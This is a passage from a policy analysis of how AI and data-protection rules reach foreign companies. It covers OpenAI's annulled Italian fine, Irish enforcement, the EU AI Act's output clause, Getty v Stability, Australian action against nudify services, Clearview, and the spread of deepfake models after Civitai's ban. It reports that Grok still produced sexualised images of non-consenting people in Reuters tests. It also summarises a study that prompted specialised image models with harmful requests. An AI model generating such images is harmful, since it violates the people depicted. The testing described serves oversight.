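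OpenAI challenged the decision in the Court of Rome. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the legal power, or competence, to decide the case. The judge examined only one of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal and did not consider whether the company had broken the law.

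This looks like successful venue shopping, but there is little evidence of motive. Business Post's *OpenAI shifts responsibility for data privacy oversight to Dublin* describes the move as a way to reduce regulatory risk. The court made no finding on intent, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). Companies rarely plan a foreign subsidiary in four days, so the fault probably did not prompt this one. OpenAI may simply have wanted to deal with one regulator instead of thirty.

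### The Court of Rome's reasoning

The GDPR does not say what happens when a company sets up in the EU halfway through a case. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), therefore relies on the Board's 2019 opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless an authority has already reached a final decision. The Irish regulator became the lead authority in February 2024 and the Garante did not decide until November, so the judge held that the Garante should have sent the case to the Irish regulator.

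The Garante had argued that only continuing violations transfer to a new regulator. It said it could still punish completed ones, such as missing a deadline for reporting a data breach, under the arrangements that applied at the time. It had sent Ireland the parts of the case it considered continuing.

The judge rejected this distinction. The Board wrote in its opinion that the problem "mainly" concerns continuing breaches, a word that does not exclude completed ones. Under the Garante's test, an authority would also have to settle what the breach was, and when it ended, before knowing whether it had the power to decide the case. The date of a final decision is much easier to establish. The court also noted that other authorities investigating OpenAI had sent their files to Ireland, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order*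 (2026).

*Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), by Theodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, and Giulio Monga, an Italian data-protection lawyer, criticises the ruling for explaining why Italy lost jurisdiction over the case but not how Ireland could gain it. They argue that a lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment, so it may not reach conduct that ended before the establishment existed. The clearest example is the unreported breach, because a company has 72 hours to report a breach after learning of it. If OpenAI learned of this one on 20 March 2023, its deadline was 23 March, a day before it incorporated the Irish subsidiary. Under the ruling, Italy can no longer punish that failure, so if Ireland cannot either, no regulator can.

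The Court of Rome did not settle whether a new lead authority can act on processing from before the company arrived, so this gap may not exist. The GDPR makes the lead authority competent for a company's cross-border processing and does not expressly exclude that earlier processing. The Board's opinion also says that a pending case continues before the new lead authority. ADVANT Nctm presumes that Ireland will take up the Italian allegations. Christakis and Monga think the question may need to go to the European Court of Justice.

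The Garante could appeal to Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation. By early December 2026, no one had reported an appeal or an Irish decision on the Italian allegations.

Unless a higher court disagrees, the ruling lets a foreign company move pending cases to the authority of a country it chooses. Suppose the chatbot company has no EU office and ten authorities are each preparing to fine it €2 million. If it sets up a genuine office in one country, and the authority there recognises the office the day before the first fine, all ten cases move to that authority. ADVANT Nctm calls the choice of country and the speed of recognition "a strategic lever for risk management". The tactic cannot undo a final decision, so an authority can keep its case by deciding sooner. The Garante had almost eleven months between the data breach and Ireland's recognition of the subsidiary.

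Italy's 2023 ban still led to changes in ChatGPT within weeks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and the annulment did not cancel OpenAI's privacy notice, its opt-out from training or its age checks. According to the same essay, no other European authority has published a final decision on the period around ChatGPT's launch. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations in 2023, when they did not need Ireland's permission to finish them, so OpenAI's move to Dublin explains only part of the inaction.

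### How lenient Ireland is

Cases in which other authorities disagreed with what Ireland proposed are better evidence of how strict it is than its high total of fines.

One such case concerned WhatsApp, which had not properly told people how it used their data. In December 2020 the Irish authority proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Authorities in several countries, including Germany, France, Italy and Poland, objected. Ireland did not accept their objections, so the dispute went to the Board. In July 2021 the Board told Ireland to find further breaches, take account of the turnover of the whole Facebook group and raise the fine. It also cut the time WhatsApp had to comply from six months to three. The final fine was €225 million, between 4.5 and 7.5 times what Ireland had proposed.

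The Board made an even larger difference in the Meta advertising case, where the fine rose more than tenfold. In both cases, choosing Ireland got the company a milder draft decision but did not protect it from a large fine. Both disputes reached the Board, however, so they do not show how Ireland handles an ordinary case.

Ireland's later record looks stricter. In 2024 it imposed €652 million in fines, more than half the EU total, mainly €310 million against LinkedIn and €251 million and €91 million against Meta. Other authorities did not object to the draft decisions in any of these three cases. In 2025 Ireland imposed €530.77 million, about 46% of the €1.15 billion total across the European Economic Area. Nearly all of Ireland's total came from one €530 million fine against TikTok, which had transferred Europeans' data to China.

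Speed is a bigger weakness. The figure of more than 97% of major cases unresolved dates from 2021, so it is a poor guide to the authority's speed today. Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'* reports that the authority concluded 208 valid cross-border complaints in 2025, up 43% on the year before. It concluded 11,734 cases of all kinds, up 12%, but received 16,160 new ones from individuals, up 45%, so its backlog is probably growing.

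Ireland has also resisted instructions to investigate. The Board told it to look further into Meta's handling of sensitive data, after a complaint made on the day the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Ireland went to court to challenge the Board's power to do this, and the EU's General Court ruled against it in January 2025, more than six and a half years after the complaint.

noyb, the campaign group behind the Meta advertising complaint, says that Ireland has "de facto not enforced the GDPR against US Big Tech". In September 2025 it criticised Ireland's choice of Niamh Sweeney, who had spent almost eight years at Meta, as one of three data protection commissioners. Her career is a reason to watch the authority's decisions about Meta, but it does not show that she has favoured the company.

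A company looking for a weak regulator might do better outside Ireland. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines worth €47,000 in total, according to PPC Land. The authority still handles offence proceedings on paper and has too few staff with legal expertise. Companies also choose Dublin for reasons that have little to do with privacy, such as tax.

### Fines announced, upheld and collected

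After an authority announces a fine, the company can challenge it in court, and payment may take years. In Ireland, the authority can collect a fine only after a court confirms it. Five well-known cases had different outcomes after the fine was announced.

| Company and authority | Announced fine | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Luxembourg | €746m in 2021 | A court annulled the fine in March 2026 but largely upheld the findings against Amazon |
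| WhatsApp, Ireland | €225m in 2021 | WhatsApp challenged the fine and the Board's decision in court |
| Meta, Ireland | €1.2bn in 2023 | Meta appealed in the Irish courts |
| OpenAI, Italy | €15m in 2024 | A court annulled the fine in March 2026 without considering the findings |
| TikTok, Ireland | €530m in 2025 | After a court ruling, Ireland began reconsidering the ban on data transfers that came with the fine |

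The TikTok entry is based on The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026). A court annulled Amazon's fine because Luxembourg's authority had not properly assessed whether the company was at fault, but the authority can still reassess the case.

According to an Alliance Risk count quoted by PPC Land, European authorities have announced €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since 2018, of which about €2.8 billion has been annulled by courts or is being contested by companies. In September 2025 noyb said that authorities had collected only 0.6% of Ireland's fines on large companies. Ireland had announced roughly €4 billion in fines by then, so the amount collected would be about €24 million.

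The two counts are hard to reconcile. If almost €4 billion in Irish fines remained unpaid, the count of contested fines is too low or some companies have not paid fines they no longer contest. Either way, noyb's figure is weak evidence that the authority is lenient, because the figure depends heavily on how long the courts take. But a company benefits from delay whoever causes it. If it can earn 5% a year on its money, paying a €200 million fine six years late saves about €50 million in today's terms.

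### Agreements instead of fines

Ireland has regulated AI more through negotiation than through fines. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme, separate from formal inquiries, in which companies discuss new AI products with the commission before launch. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It resumed the plan almost a year later with clearer notices, a better way to object and technical measures to remove identifying details.

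The authority took a harder line with X, the social network whose users' posts helped train the chatbot Grok. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop the training. This was the first time a lead authority had used such powers against AI. X agreed to stop using the data and later made this commitment permanent, but it covered only posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024.

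In April 2025 the authority opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully trained Grok on Europeans' public posts. It opened another in February 2026, after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Unlike a voluntary discussion, a formal inquiry can end in a fine of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

Meanwhile, X was also training its models on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X suspended this in November 2026 at the Irish authority's request, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). An agent that reads a user's messages also reads those written by friends and colleagues, who may not know the agent exists.

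On 4 December the authority announced that several other plans had changed. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) reports that companies that had planned to train models on private messages their agents could reach had promised not to. The Commission is still discussing other sensitive data, such as health records.

These agreements took effect much sooner than a fine would have, and an agreement not to train prevents harm that a later fine could not undo. But outsiders can hardly check them, because the December statement does not name the companies and their exact promises are not public. Negotiation also skips the steps in which other countries have a formal say. The Board could raise WhatsApp's fine because Ireland had circulated a draft, but with a private promise the other authorities have no draft to object to.

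### Companies with no EU office

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose chatbot became popular in January 2025, has no establishment in the EU, so it has no lead authority and every national authority can investigate it. Italy's authority, the Garante, was among the first to act. DeepSeek told it that European law did not apply, and on 30 January 2025 the Garante barred the company from processing Italian users' data. The ban was still in force in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. In June 2025 Berlin's authority reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content and asked them to consider removing it. Christakis and Monga count about a dozen authorities with parallel investigations.

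Staying outside the one-stop shop therefore exposes a company to many investigations, each with a separate possible fine, and one slow regulator cannot hold up the others. How much this matters to the company depends on what it has in Europe. OpenAI had paying customers and business partners there, and it provided a €15 million guarantee when the court asked for one. An authority may struggle to collect anything from a company with no European assets, as several found with Clearview AI, an American face-search company.

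Smaller AI companies can face the same exposure. In July 2026 the Garante fined Character Technologies, the American operator of the chatbot Character.AI, €158,000. Radiocor's *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI* (2026) reports that the breaches included poor information for users and weak protection for children. The company had also been late to appoint an EU representative, a contact person the GDPR requires of many foreign companies with no EU establishment. A representative does not count as an establishment, so appointing one earlier would not have given the company a lead authority.

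If DeepSeek opened a genuine European office now, its pending cases would all go to the authority there under the Rome ruling. Christakis and Monga fear that nobody could then punish what DeepSeek did before opening the office. If they are wrong, the new lead authority would take over a dozen cases and could decide them together, which might be quicker than a dozen separate investigations. It would also have to consider objections from the authorities that sent them.

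### The new rules on cross-border cases

In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation on how authorities handle cross-border cases, which applies from 2 April 2027. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to send out its draft decision, plus up to 12 more in the most complex cases. In simpler cases, the authorities can use a shorter procedure that should finish within 12 months. The lead authority must send the others an early summary of the main issues, so they can argue about the scope of an investigation before it ends.

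The regulation also sets common rules on which complaints authorities must accept, and gives companies and complainants clearer rights to comment before a decision. Critics of an earlier draft said it would create about ten types of procedure and slow cases down, according to PPC Land. The deadlines should help most where an authority would otherwise do nothing for years, and less where it quickly drafts a lenient decision. They do not stop a company from choosing its lead authority. The Union authority that Brito Bastos and Pałka propose would prevent that choice in the largest cases.

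The regulation came too late for the OpenAI case, and would probably not have saved the Italian fine if it had applied in 2024. Its rules on deadlines and early summaries do not determine which authority takes the lead when a company sets up in the EU partway through a case, so the judge would still have had to rely on the Board's 2019 opinion.

The deadlines could have mattered more in Dublin. If they had run from 15 February 2024, when Ireland recognised OpenAI's subsidiary, the Irish authority would have had to send the other authorities a draft decision by mid-May 2025, or by mid-May 2026 with the full extension. The Garante could then have objected to a weak draft and taken the dispute to the Board.

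## Can rules reach a model or a supplier located abroad?

The EU AI Act applies to some companies that have never sold an AI system in the EU. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers (companies that develop AI systems) that put a system on the EU market, wherever they are based. Article 2(1)(c) also covers foreign providers and deployers (companies that use AI systems in their work) "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

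### Sending data abroad and getting the output back

Suppose a Belgian retailer wants to pick 50 people to interview from 5,000 job applicants. AI that ranks applicants is high-risk under the Act, so its provider must check the training data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. The retailer looks for a cheaper route:

1. It sends the CVs to a contractor in a country with no AI law.
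2. The contractor ranks them with a system that it built itself and does not sell.
3. The contractor sends back a list of 50 names.
4. The retailer interviews those 50 people in Brussels.

Without the output clause, the Act might not cover anyone in this case. The contractor supplied no AI system in the EU, the retailer never ran one, and only CVs and a list of names crossed the border. Under the clause, the contractor has the duties of both a provider and a deployer, because the retailer uses the list in Belgium. EU lawmakers described almost exactly this arrangement in recital 22, in the Act's preamble, and said they wanted "to prevent the circumvention of this Regulation".

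Article 2(1)(c) of the EU AI Act covers output used in the Union, while Recital 22 refers to output "intended to be used" there. If an American consultancy uses AI to write a report for a client in Chicago, and the client forwards it to someone in Madrid, the consultancy could have duties under the article that it could not have foreseen. A court would probably use the recital to limit the article to companies that intended their output for the EU.

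The output clause of the EU AI Act applies to a provider abroad when its system's output is used in the Union. *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Gmeiner, 2026) describes the Act more broadly, as covering any provider whose systems affect people in the Union. If an employer in Texas uses AI to reject an applicant in France for a job in Texas, the decision affects someone in the Union, but the employer uses the output in Texas.

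The clause has applied since 2 February 2025, but few of the duties it could impose on a foreign contractor apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027, so the retailer's contractor has no such duties yet. But the Act's bans already apply. A contractor that analysed recordings of a Belgian company's staff to infer their emotions, and reported the results to their manager, would break a ban that has applied since February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

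No regulator appears to have relied on the output clause in a published decision, and enforcing it will be hard. The Belgian authority would first have to discover that the list came from an AI system abroad. The Act requires foreign providers to appoint an EU representative before they make a high-risk system available on the EU market, but the contractor never makes its system available there, so it may not need one. The retailer is an easier target, because it remains responsible for the applicants' data under the GDPR and must account for where it sent the data. The clause's main effect may be that clients start asking foreign contractors for proof of compliance.

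American courts seem unlikely to stop American companies from following the Act. Gmeiner argues that some of its obligations would raise serious free-speech problems if Congress enacted them. But a company that applies them to keep its European customers does so voluntarily, so American users have no government action to challenge in court. This argument would not help a European regulator collect a fine from a company that refuses to comply.

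### Training where the law allows copying

Developers who choose a training location based on its copyright law have good reason to consider Japan and Singapore, which have two of the broadest exceptions.

| | Japan | Singapore | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can companies copy works to train commercial models? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can owners opt out? | The law has no general opt-out | No, and a contract cannot remove the exception | Yes, in machine-readable form for works online |
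| Main limits | The purpose must not be to enjoy the work's expression, and the copying must not unreasonably harm the owner | The developer needs lawful access and cannot use the copies for anything else | The developer needs lawful access and can keep the copies only as long as the analysis requires |

Japan's culture agency said in 2024 that the country's copyright exception does not cover training meant to make a model reproduce the expression of particular works. But a developer could still lawfully buy a French novelist's e-books, copy them in Singapore despite her opt-out, and sell the resulting chatbot in Paris.

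The AI Act's drafters tried to prevent providers from gaining an edge in the EU by training models under looser copyright rules elsewhere. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including copyright holders' opt-outs. Recital 106 adds that this applies to every provider on the EU market "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" take place.

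EU copyright law does not cover copying in Singapore, so a developer can argue that its policy for complying with that law need not cover such copying either. The European Commission can reply that this reading would make the recital pointless. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but cannot add duties that its articles lack, so the European Court of Justice may have to decide.

Only the Commission can enforce this duty. The novelist can report a developer that ignored her opt-out, but she must rely on the Commission to act. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine these providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice, which commits them to following machine-readable opt-outs when they collect material from the web. Meta refused to sign, and xAI, which makes Grok, signed only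 the chapter on safety and security. Outsiders can only partly check whether the signatories follow opt-outs, because the training summaries that the Act requires list the main websites a developer used but not individual works.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

British law has no equivalent of recital 106. Stability AI, a London company, released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download. It accepted that it had trained the model on at least some pictures from Getty's websites. Getty sued in 2023. By the trial in June 2025, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK and dropped its main claim, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. Stability's London office made no difference because this claim depended on where the copying took place.

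Getty still had an argument based on importing. British law lets a copyright owner act against someone who knowingly imports an "infringing copy", which can include an article made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. The rule stops people from printing pirated books abroad and shipping them in. Getty argued that the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into a picture, were such an article because training the model in Britain would have involved copying Getty's photographs.

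The High Court (2025) rejected the argument on 4 November. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article can be intangible, so a downloaded model can count as one. But she held that the weights were not an infringing copy because they do not store the photographs and never did. By the same reasoning, a painter who copied photographs in a foreign studio to improve her technique would not be importing a copy if she brought only her own new paintings to London.

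Getty did win a narrow trademark claim over some of what the model produced in Britain, because early versions had put its watermark on some pictures shown to British users. University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that companies can train abroad beyond the reach of British copyright law. This is right about training itself, as long as the High Court's ruling stands. A generated picture that closely copied a photograph could still infringe copyright if someone made or published it in Britain, but the court did not decide that because Getty had dropped its copyright claim about outputs.

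The result also depends on what a model stores. The Munich court in the Suno case ruled that a model infringed copyright in Germany by memorising songs, even though it was trained in the United States. A British court might reach a similar conclusion if it found a recognisable photograph in a model's weights.

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal, calling the point "both novel and important", according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. She noted that no British court had considered the question and that the answer could affect other software. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that the Court of Appeal would hear the case that week. No judgment had been reported by early December.

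A win for Getty would mainly threaten companies that let people in Britain download their models. A company that keeps its weights on American servers and sells access over the internet brings no article into the country, so it would probably be unaffected. Getty is still suing Stability over the training, but because that took place abroad, the case is in a Californian court, where developers can argue fair use.

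### Nudify services in Australia

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has had more visible success with foreign services than any European authority has had with the output clause. In September 2025 it formally warned a UK-based company for breaking a mandatory standard on child sexual abuse material. Australian schoolchildren had used the company's nudify services to make fake nudes of their classmates. According to eSafety, the services offered a "schoolgirl" option and advertised undressing "any girl". The company withdrew from Australia in November.

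More providers followed in 2026, after new codes took effect in March requiring services that can generate sexual images to check users' ages. When a provider in Argentina ignored its first approach, eSafety issued a formal direction giving the company 14 days to comply (eSafety, 2026). The company faced civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million, and eSafety could have ordered search engines to delist its site. eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia* reports that a service it had directed to comply the month before, apparently the Argentine one, withdrew along with two associated services.

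| Date | Services | Australian visits a month | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Three run by a UK-based company | About 100,000 | Withdrew, then returned under a new owner with age checks |
| By June 2026 | Three linked services | 50,000 to the largest | Withdrew until they have age checks |
| June 2026 | One run by another company | Not published | Promised to comply within three weeks |

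eSafety says that these were Australia's seven most-used nudify services. The Argentine provider is the best evidence that the law can move a supplier with little reason to cooperate. The first company was British, and a business in a friendly country may worry more about its reputation and about whether an Australian court could reach it.

The effect on the total number of fake nudes is less clear. Australian traffic to the Argentine service rose sharply over roughly the six months after the first withdrawal, to nearly 40,000 visits in March 2026. If all those visits had moved from the three British services, this service alone would account for a displacement rate of 40,000 ÷ 100,000, or 0.4. Its actual contribution was smaller, because some of its visitors must have been there before. But visitors could also have moved to other services, and eSafety has not published figures for the whole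 market. It also did not attribute the rise to the withdrawals.

Background growth might explain some of the increase. Worldwide visits to the ten leading nudify sites roughly quadrupled in the year to October 2026, judging by counts from Indicator and Mantzarlis. The two counts may not cover the same sites, but if they are comparable, the Argentine service would probably have gained Australian visitors even without a ban.

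The announcements also include no figures on how many Australians got around the blocks with a VPN, a service that makes a user appear to be in another country. On the three services that withdrew in 2026, Australian visitors could still see a blurred landing page but could not log in. A teenager who understood why they were blocked could try again through a VPN. eSafety's commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said age checks add friction and are "by no means a silver bullet".

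The rules also required little of the services that stayed or returned. The codes are meant to keep children out, so a service that checks ages can comply and still let an adult upload a photograph of a colleague. Inman Grant expected the first withdrawal to reduce the number of schoolchildren harmed. That number would be the best measure of success, but eSafety did not report in its later announcements whether it fell.

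In December 2026 Australia went further with a new law, described in Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*, that lets eSafety issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites used mainly to make fake nudes. eSafety no longer has to rely on a provider agreeing to geoblock Australia.

The EU's ban on nudifiers, which began the same month, also requires more of providers than age checks. It forbids AI systems that make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Mantzarlis and his co-author Benjamin Shultz found that the leading sites mostly respond by asking users to tick a box confirming that they have consent. The two uploaded a lifelike AI-generated photograph to ten sites, to avoid using one of a real person. None rejected it because of its content, and six showed them a nude version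 for free. Because the person in the image was invented, the test could not show whether the sites would detect that consent was missing, so the reporters suggest that regulators test them with real photographs that people donate for the purpose.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the web and sells police forces a tool to search them. Authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it a total of about €96 million between 2022 and 2024. Britain's data-protection regulator fined it more than £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. The privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in Austria in October 2025, saying the company had ignored the EU decisions and challenged only the British one. None of the EU authorities appears to have collected its fine.

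The British case is about whether the law applies to Clearview at all. The UK GDPR, like the EU's, covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the country. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that the regulator had no power over Clearview because the company served foreign police and security agencies. On 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal largely reversed that decision, and Clearview appealed.

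Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, describes the three questions before the judges:

1. Does Clearview itself monitor people in Britain? If so, it loses the appeal.
2. If only its customers do, is Clearview's processing related closely enough to their monitoring for British law to apply?
3. If so, does Clearview escape the law because those customers are foreign states?

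Privacy International, a campaign group that joined the case on the regulator's side, argues that only a state can claim a state's protection. Otherwise, it says, any business could put its data processing beyond British law by signing up foreign police forces as customers.

Clearview denies that it monitors behaviour and says that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). If such an order would end its business, complying would cost Clearview everything it earns, while ignoring a fine costs it little as long as it stays out of Europe. The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026, and no ruling had been reported by early December. A ruling for the regulator would clarify how far the law reaches, but it would not give the regulator a way to collect money from Clearview.

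Two other methods have worked better. In 2021 Sweden's data-protection authority fined the Swedish police for using Clearview's tool, which enforced the rule against the customer instead of the supplier. In the United States, where Clearview could not ignore the courts, the ACLU sued the company under an Illinois law on biometric data. Clearview settled in 2022 and agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide.

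### Geoblocking Grok

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. eSafety reported that complaints about Grok rose from almost none to several in a couple of weeks, and it wrote to X about its safeguards. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom opened an investigation in Britain.

On 14 January 2026, X said that Grok's account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people anywhere in the world to put them in revealing clothes such as bikinis. X also limited making and editing images through that account to paying subscribers. In countries where pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear are illegal, X said it would use a geoblock to stop users from generating them.

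The geoblock still let users elsewhere generate such pictures from a written description. The announcement concerned Grok on X and did not mention the separate Grok app and website. Elon Musk, who controls X, said Grok's adult setting in the United States would allow bare breasts on imaginary adults and that the rules elsewhere would vary with local law.

The new limits did not work reliably even where they applied. Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised versions, often saying that the person shown had not agreed. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests and, about two weeks later, for 29 of 43, which suggests some improvement but not a working ban.

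Geoblocking depends on where the user is, but the person harmed by a fake nude may be in another country. If a man in a country with no law on fake nudes makes one of a woman in Manchester and sends it to her colleagues, she is not protected even if X has kept its promise to block the feature in Britain. A rule that applied to pictures of people in Britain would cover her, whoever made the picture, but X would have to work out where the person in the photograph lives. Blocking the feature everywhere, as X said it had done for edited photographs, avoids that problem.

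### Why some suppliers comply and others do not

Australia requires nudify sites to check users' ages, and a site that complies keeps its adult customers. The EU bans the sites' main product, so a site that complied would lose nearly all its EU revenue. Australia's results are therefore a poor guide to how many sites will leave the EU voluntarily.

Destination rules have changed the behaviour of suppliers that have customers to lose and can afford to comply. Examples include Australia's seven nudify services and Hugging Face, which changed its terms after a warning from eSafety. X is a partial case, because it changed some features everywhere but kept others wherever the law allowed them. 4chan and Clearview, which have no local customers, have paid nothing, and a larger fine would probably not have changed that.

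The evidence that rules can reach models trained abroad is so far mostly developers' promises. Some of the biggest developers have said they will respect European opt-outs, but none has publicly retrained a model because recital 106 required it. Britain has not tried to impose such a condition, and its courts have so far let a London company sell a model in Britain that it trained in the United States on photographs it had no licence to use.

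## What happens to models when a hub tightens its rules?

Civitai, the busiest hub for image models, deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after banning them in May 2025. By July its users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. That is about one model in ten, but their share of use could differ because people use popular models far more than obscure ones. Nobody has measured how many fake images people made with these models before or after the ban.

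### Civitai before the ban

Civitai's users share image models, post pictures made with them and pay one another in a currency called Buzz. Two research teams counted its models of real people shortly before the ban. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" at the end of 2024, with 14.9 million downloads in total. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found 33,804 add-on files flagged "person of interest" in January 2025. The counts used different labels but were almost the same, so about 34,000 is a good baseline. Uploaders added almost 2,400 celebrity models in December 2024. At that pace there would have been about 46,000 by the end of May, which makes a deletion of 50,000 believable.

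Hawkins and colleagues also examined 2,083 models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 96% depicted women, and nothing suggested that any of them had consented. Some of the people were not famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Civitai's rules banned sexual pictures of real people on the site but not the models that could make them, so an uploader could offer a model of an actress alongside a few non-sexual sample pictures.

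Civitai had already tried a narrower ban in August 2024, when it prohibited bounties that asked for a picture or model of a real person. Bounties are offers of Buzz for a picture or model made to order. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) identified 323 such requests among 4,847 bounties posted by January 2025. Some were still on the site when they wrote up their results a year later. These may be old pages that Civitai never removed, but users have little reason to leave a hub that enforces its rule so loosely.

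### Pressure from card processors

On 23 April 2025 Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis and several fetishes. It also stopped users from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find. 404 Media attributed the changes to pressure from payment processors.

Civitai lost its card processor despite tightening its rules. In May it announced that it would pause card payments from the 23rd, which would stop users from buying Buzz or starting a membership, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

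On 22 May 2025 Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. The ban covered innocent pictures, private individuals and even fan art of Indiana Jones, because Harrison Ford played him. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called the removal "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", and Civitai had to finish it that week. The company also cited the EU AI Act and the Take It Down Act, an American law against sharing intimate images without consent that President Trump had just signed. Neither law orders a hub to delete a harmless model of a film star, so the payment talks better explain why the ban was so broad and sudden.

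Pressure from payment processors moved lawful pornography that did not depict real people away from ordinary card payments, but Civitai kept hosting it. In October Civitai (2025) announced that Civitai Green, its safe-for-work version, was now a separate platform that took credit cards. The main site kept adult content but required a different kind of Buzz to generate it.

### How much moved to Hugging Face

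Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their models before it deleted them. Volunteers had begun organising on the chat service Discord earlier in May, and they copied more models after the announcement. In July, 404 Media searched for copies using a list of deleted models from Wagner and Cetinic and found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face. Hawkins and colleagues had found almost 200 models of real people there in December 2024. Their count left out little-used models, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the increase was clearly large.

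If 404 Media found all the copies and Civitai deleted exactly 50,000 models, the displacement rate was 5,000 ÷ 50,000, or 0.1, and the net reduction was 45,000 models.

The displacement rate could be much higher when measured by downloads, because volunteers probably saved popular models first. In the count by Hawkins and colleagues, the 100 most popular celebrity models made up 0.3% of the total but 9.6% of the downloads. If the 5,000 copies had accounted for half of all downloads on Civitai, and people kept downloading them at the same pace, the rate would be 0.5.

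But users probably did not follow as quickly. Anyone could browse Civitai's models by name and look at samples, while the copies on Hugging Face had uninformative names, and users needed a separate search site to identify them. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would, "at least temporarily, significantly hamper" the making of fake pornography. Tensor.Art, another hub, soon restricted celebrity models under the same pressure, which left uploaders, in 404 Media's words, "running out of easy hosting options".

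Neither rate includes copies that people already had. Wagner and Cetinic point out that a ban does not affect models on users' own computers or in private channels. Someone who saved a model in 2024 could keep using it without that use appearing in any hub's figures.

Hugging Face's written rules were no looser than Civitai's had been, but it did not enforce them against the copied models. Hawkins and colleagues thought that models of real people probably broke Hugging Face's rules, which banned content published without the consent of the people it represented. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade such models, though the policy did ban sexual content made without consent.

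### What the *Monet* study counted

The widest evidence on how models spread comes from Wang and colleagues, who searched eight sites for image models built for purposes that hubs prohibit or restrict. They worked in four steps:

1. They read the policies of seven hubs and grouped everything that at least one hub prohibits or restricts into 17 types. The eighth site, the archive CivArchive, publishes no policy.
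2. They searched all eight sites for 99 words based on those policies, which produced 42,906 candidate models.
3. They used GPT-5 to check each model's title, tags, description and samples, and kept the 28,948 that clearly make images from text.
4. They used GPT-5 again to sort these models by what they advertise. It assigned 23,947 to at least one of the 17 types.

Two experts checked samples of 500 models at each of the last two steps. Every model that GPT-5 kept in the third step did make images from text, but it missed about one in ten of the models that qualified. In the fourth step, about 12% of the labels it assigned were wrong. For example, one uploader warned people not to use a model for political manipulation, and GPT-5 treated the warning as advertising that use.

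The researchers also tested whether the models do what their uploaders advertise. They gave harmful prompts to 170 of them and to the general-purpose models they were built from, and another AI model scored the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. On prompts that matched their advertised purpose, the specialised models averaged 3.49 with the uploaders' suggested trigger words, compared with 3.07 for the general-purpose models. Deleting a specialised model therefore makes only a modest difference where the general-purpose model can produce similar pictures. It probably matters more for a model of a private person, whose face the general-purpose model has never learned.

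The count includes models even if the hub hosting them allowed them. The largest type, sexualised poses and props, accounts for 17,499 listings, or 73% of the total. Only three of the seven hubs prohibit or restrict this type.

The researchers report that 40.76% of the listings were mirrored, meaning that a site had copied them from another. The sites differ greatly:

| Site | Listings | Copies from another site |
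|---|---|---|
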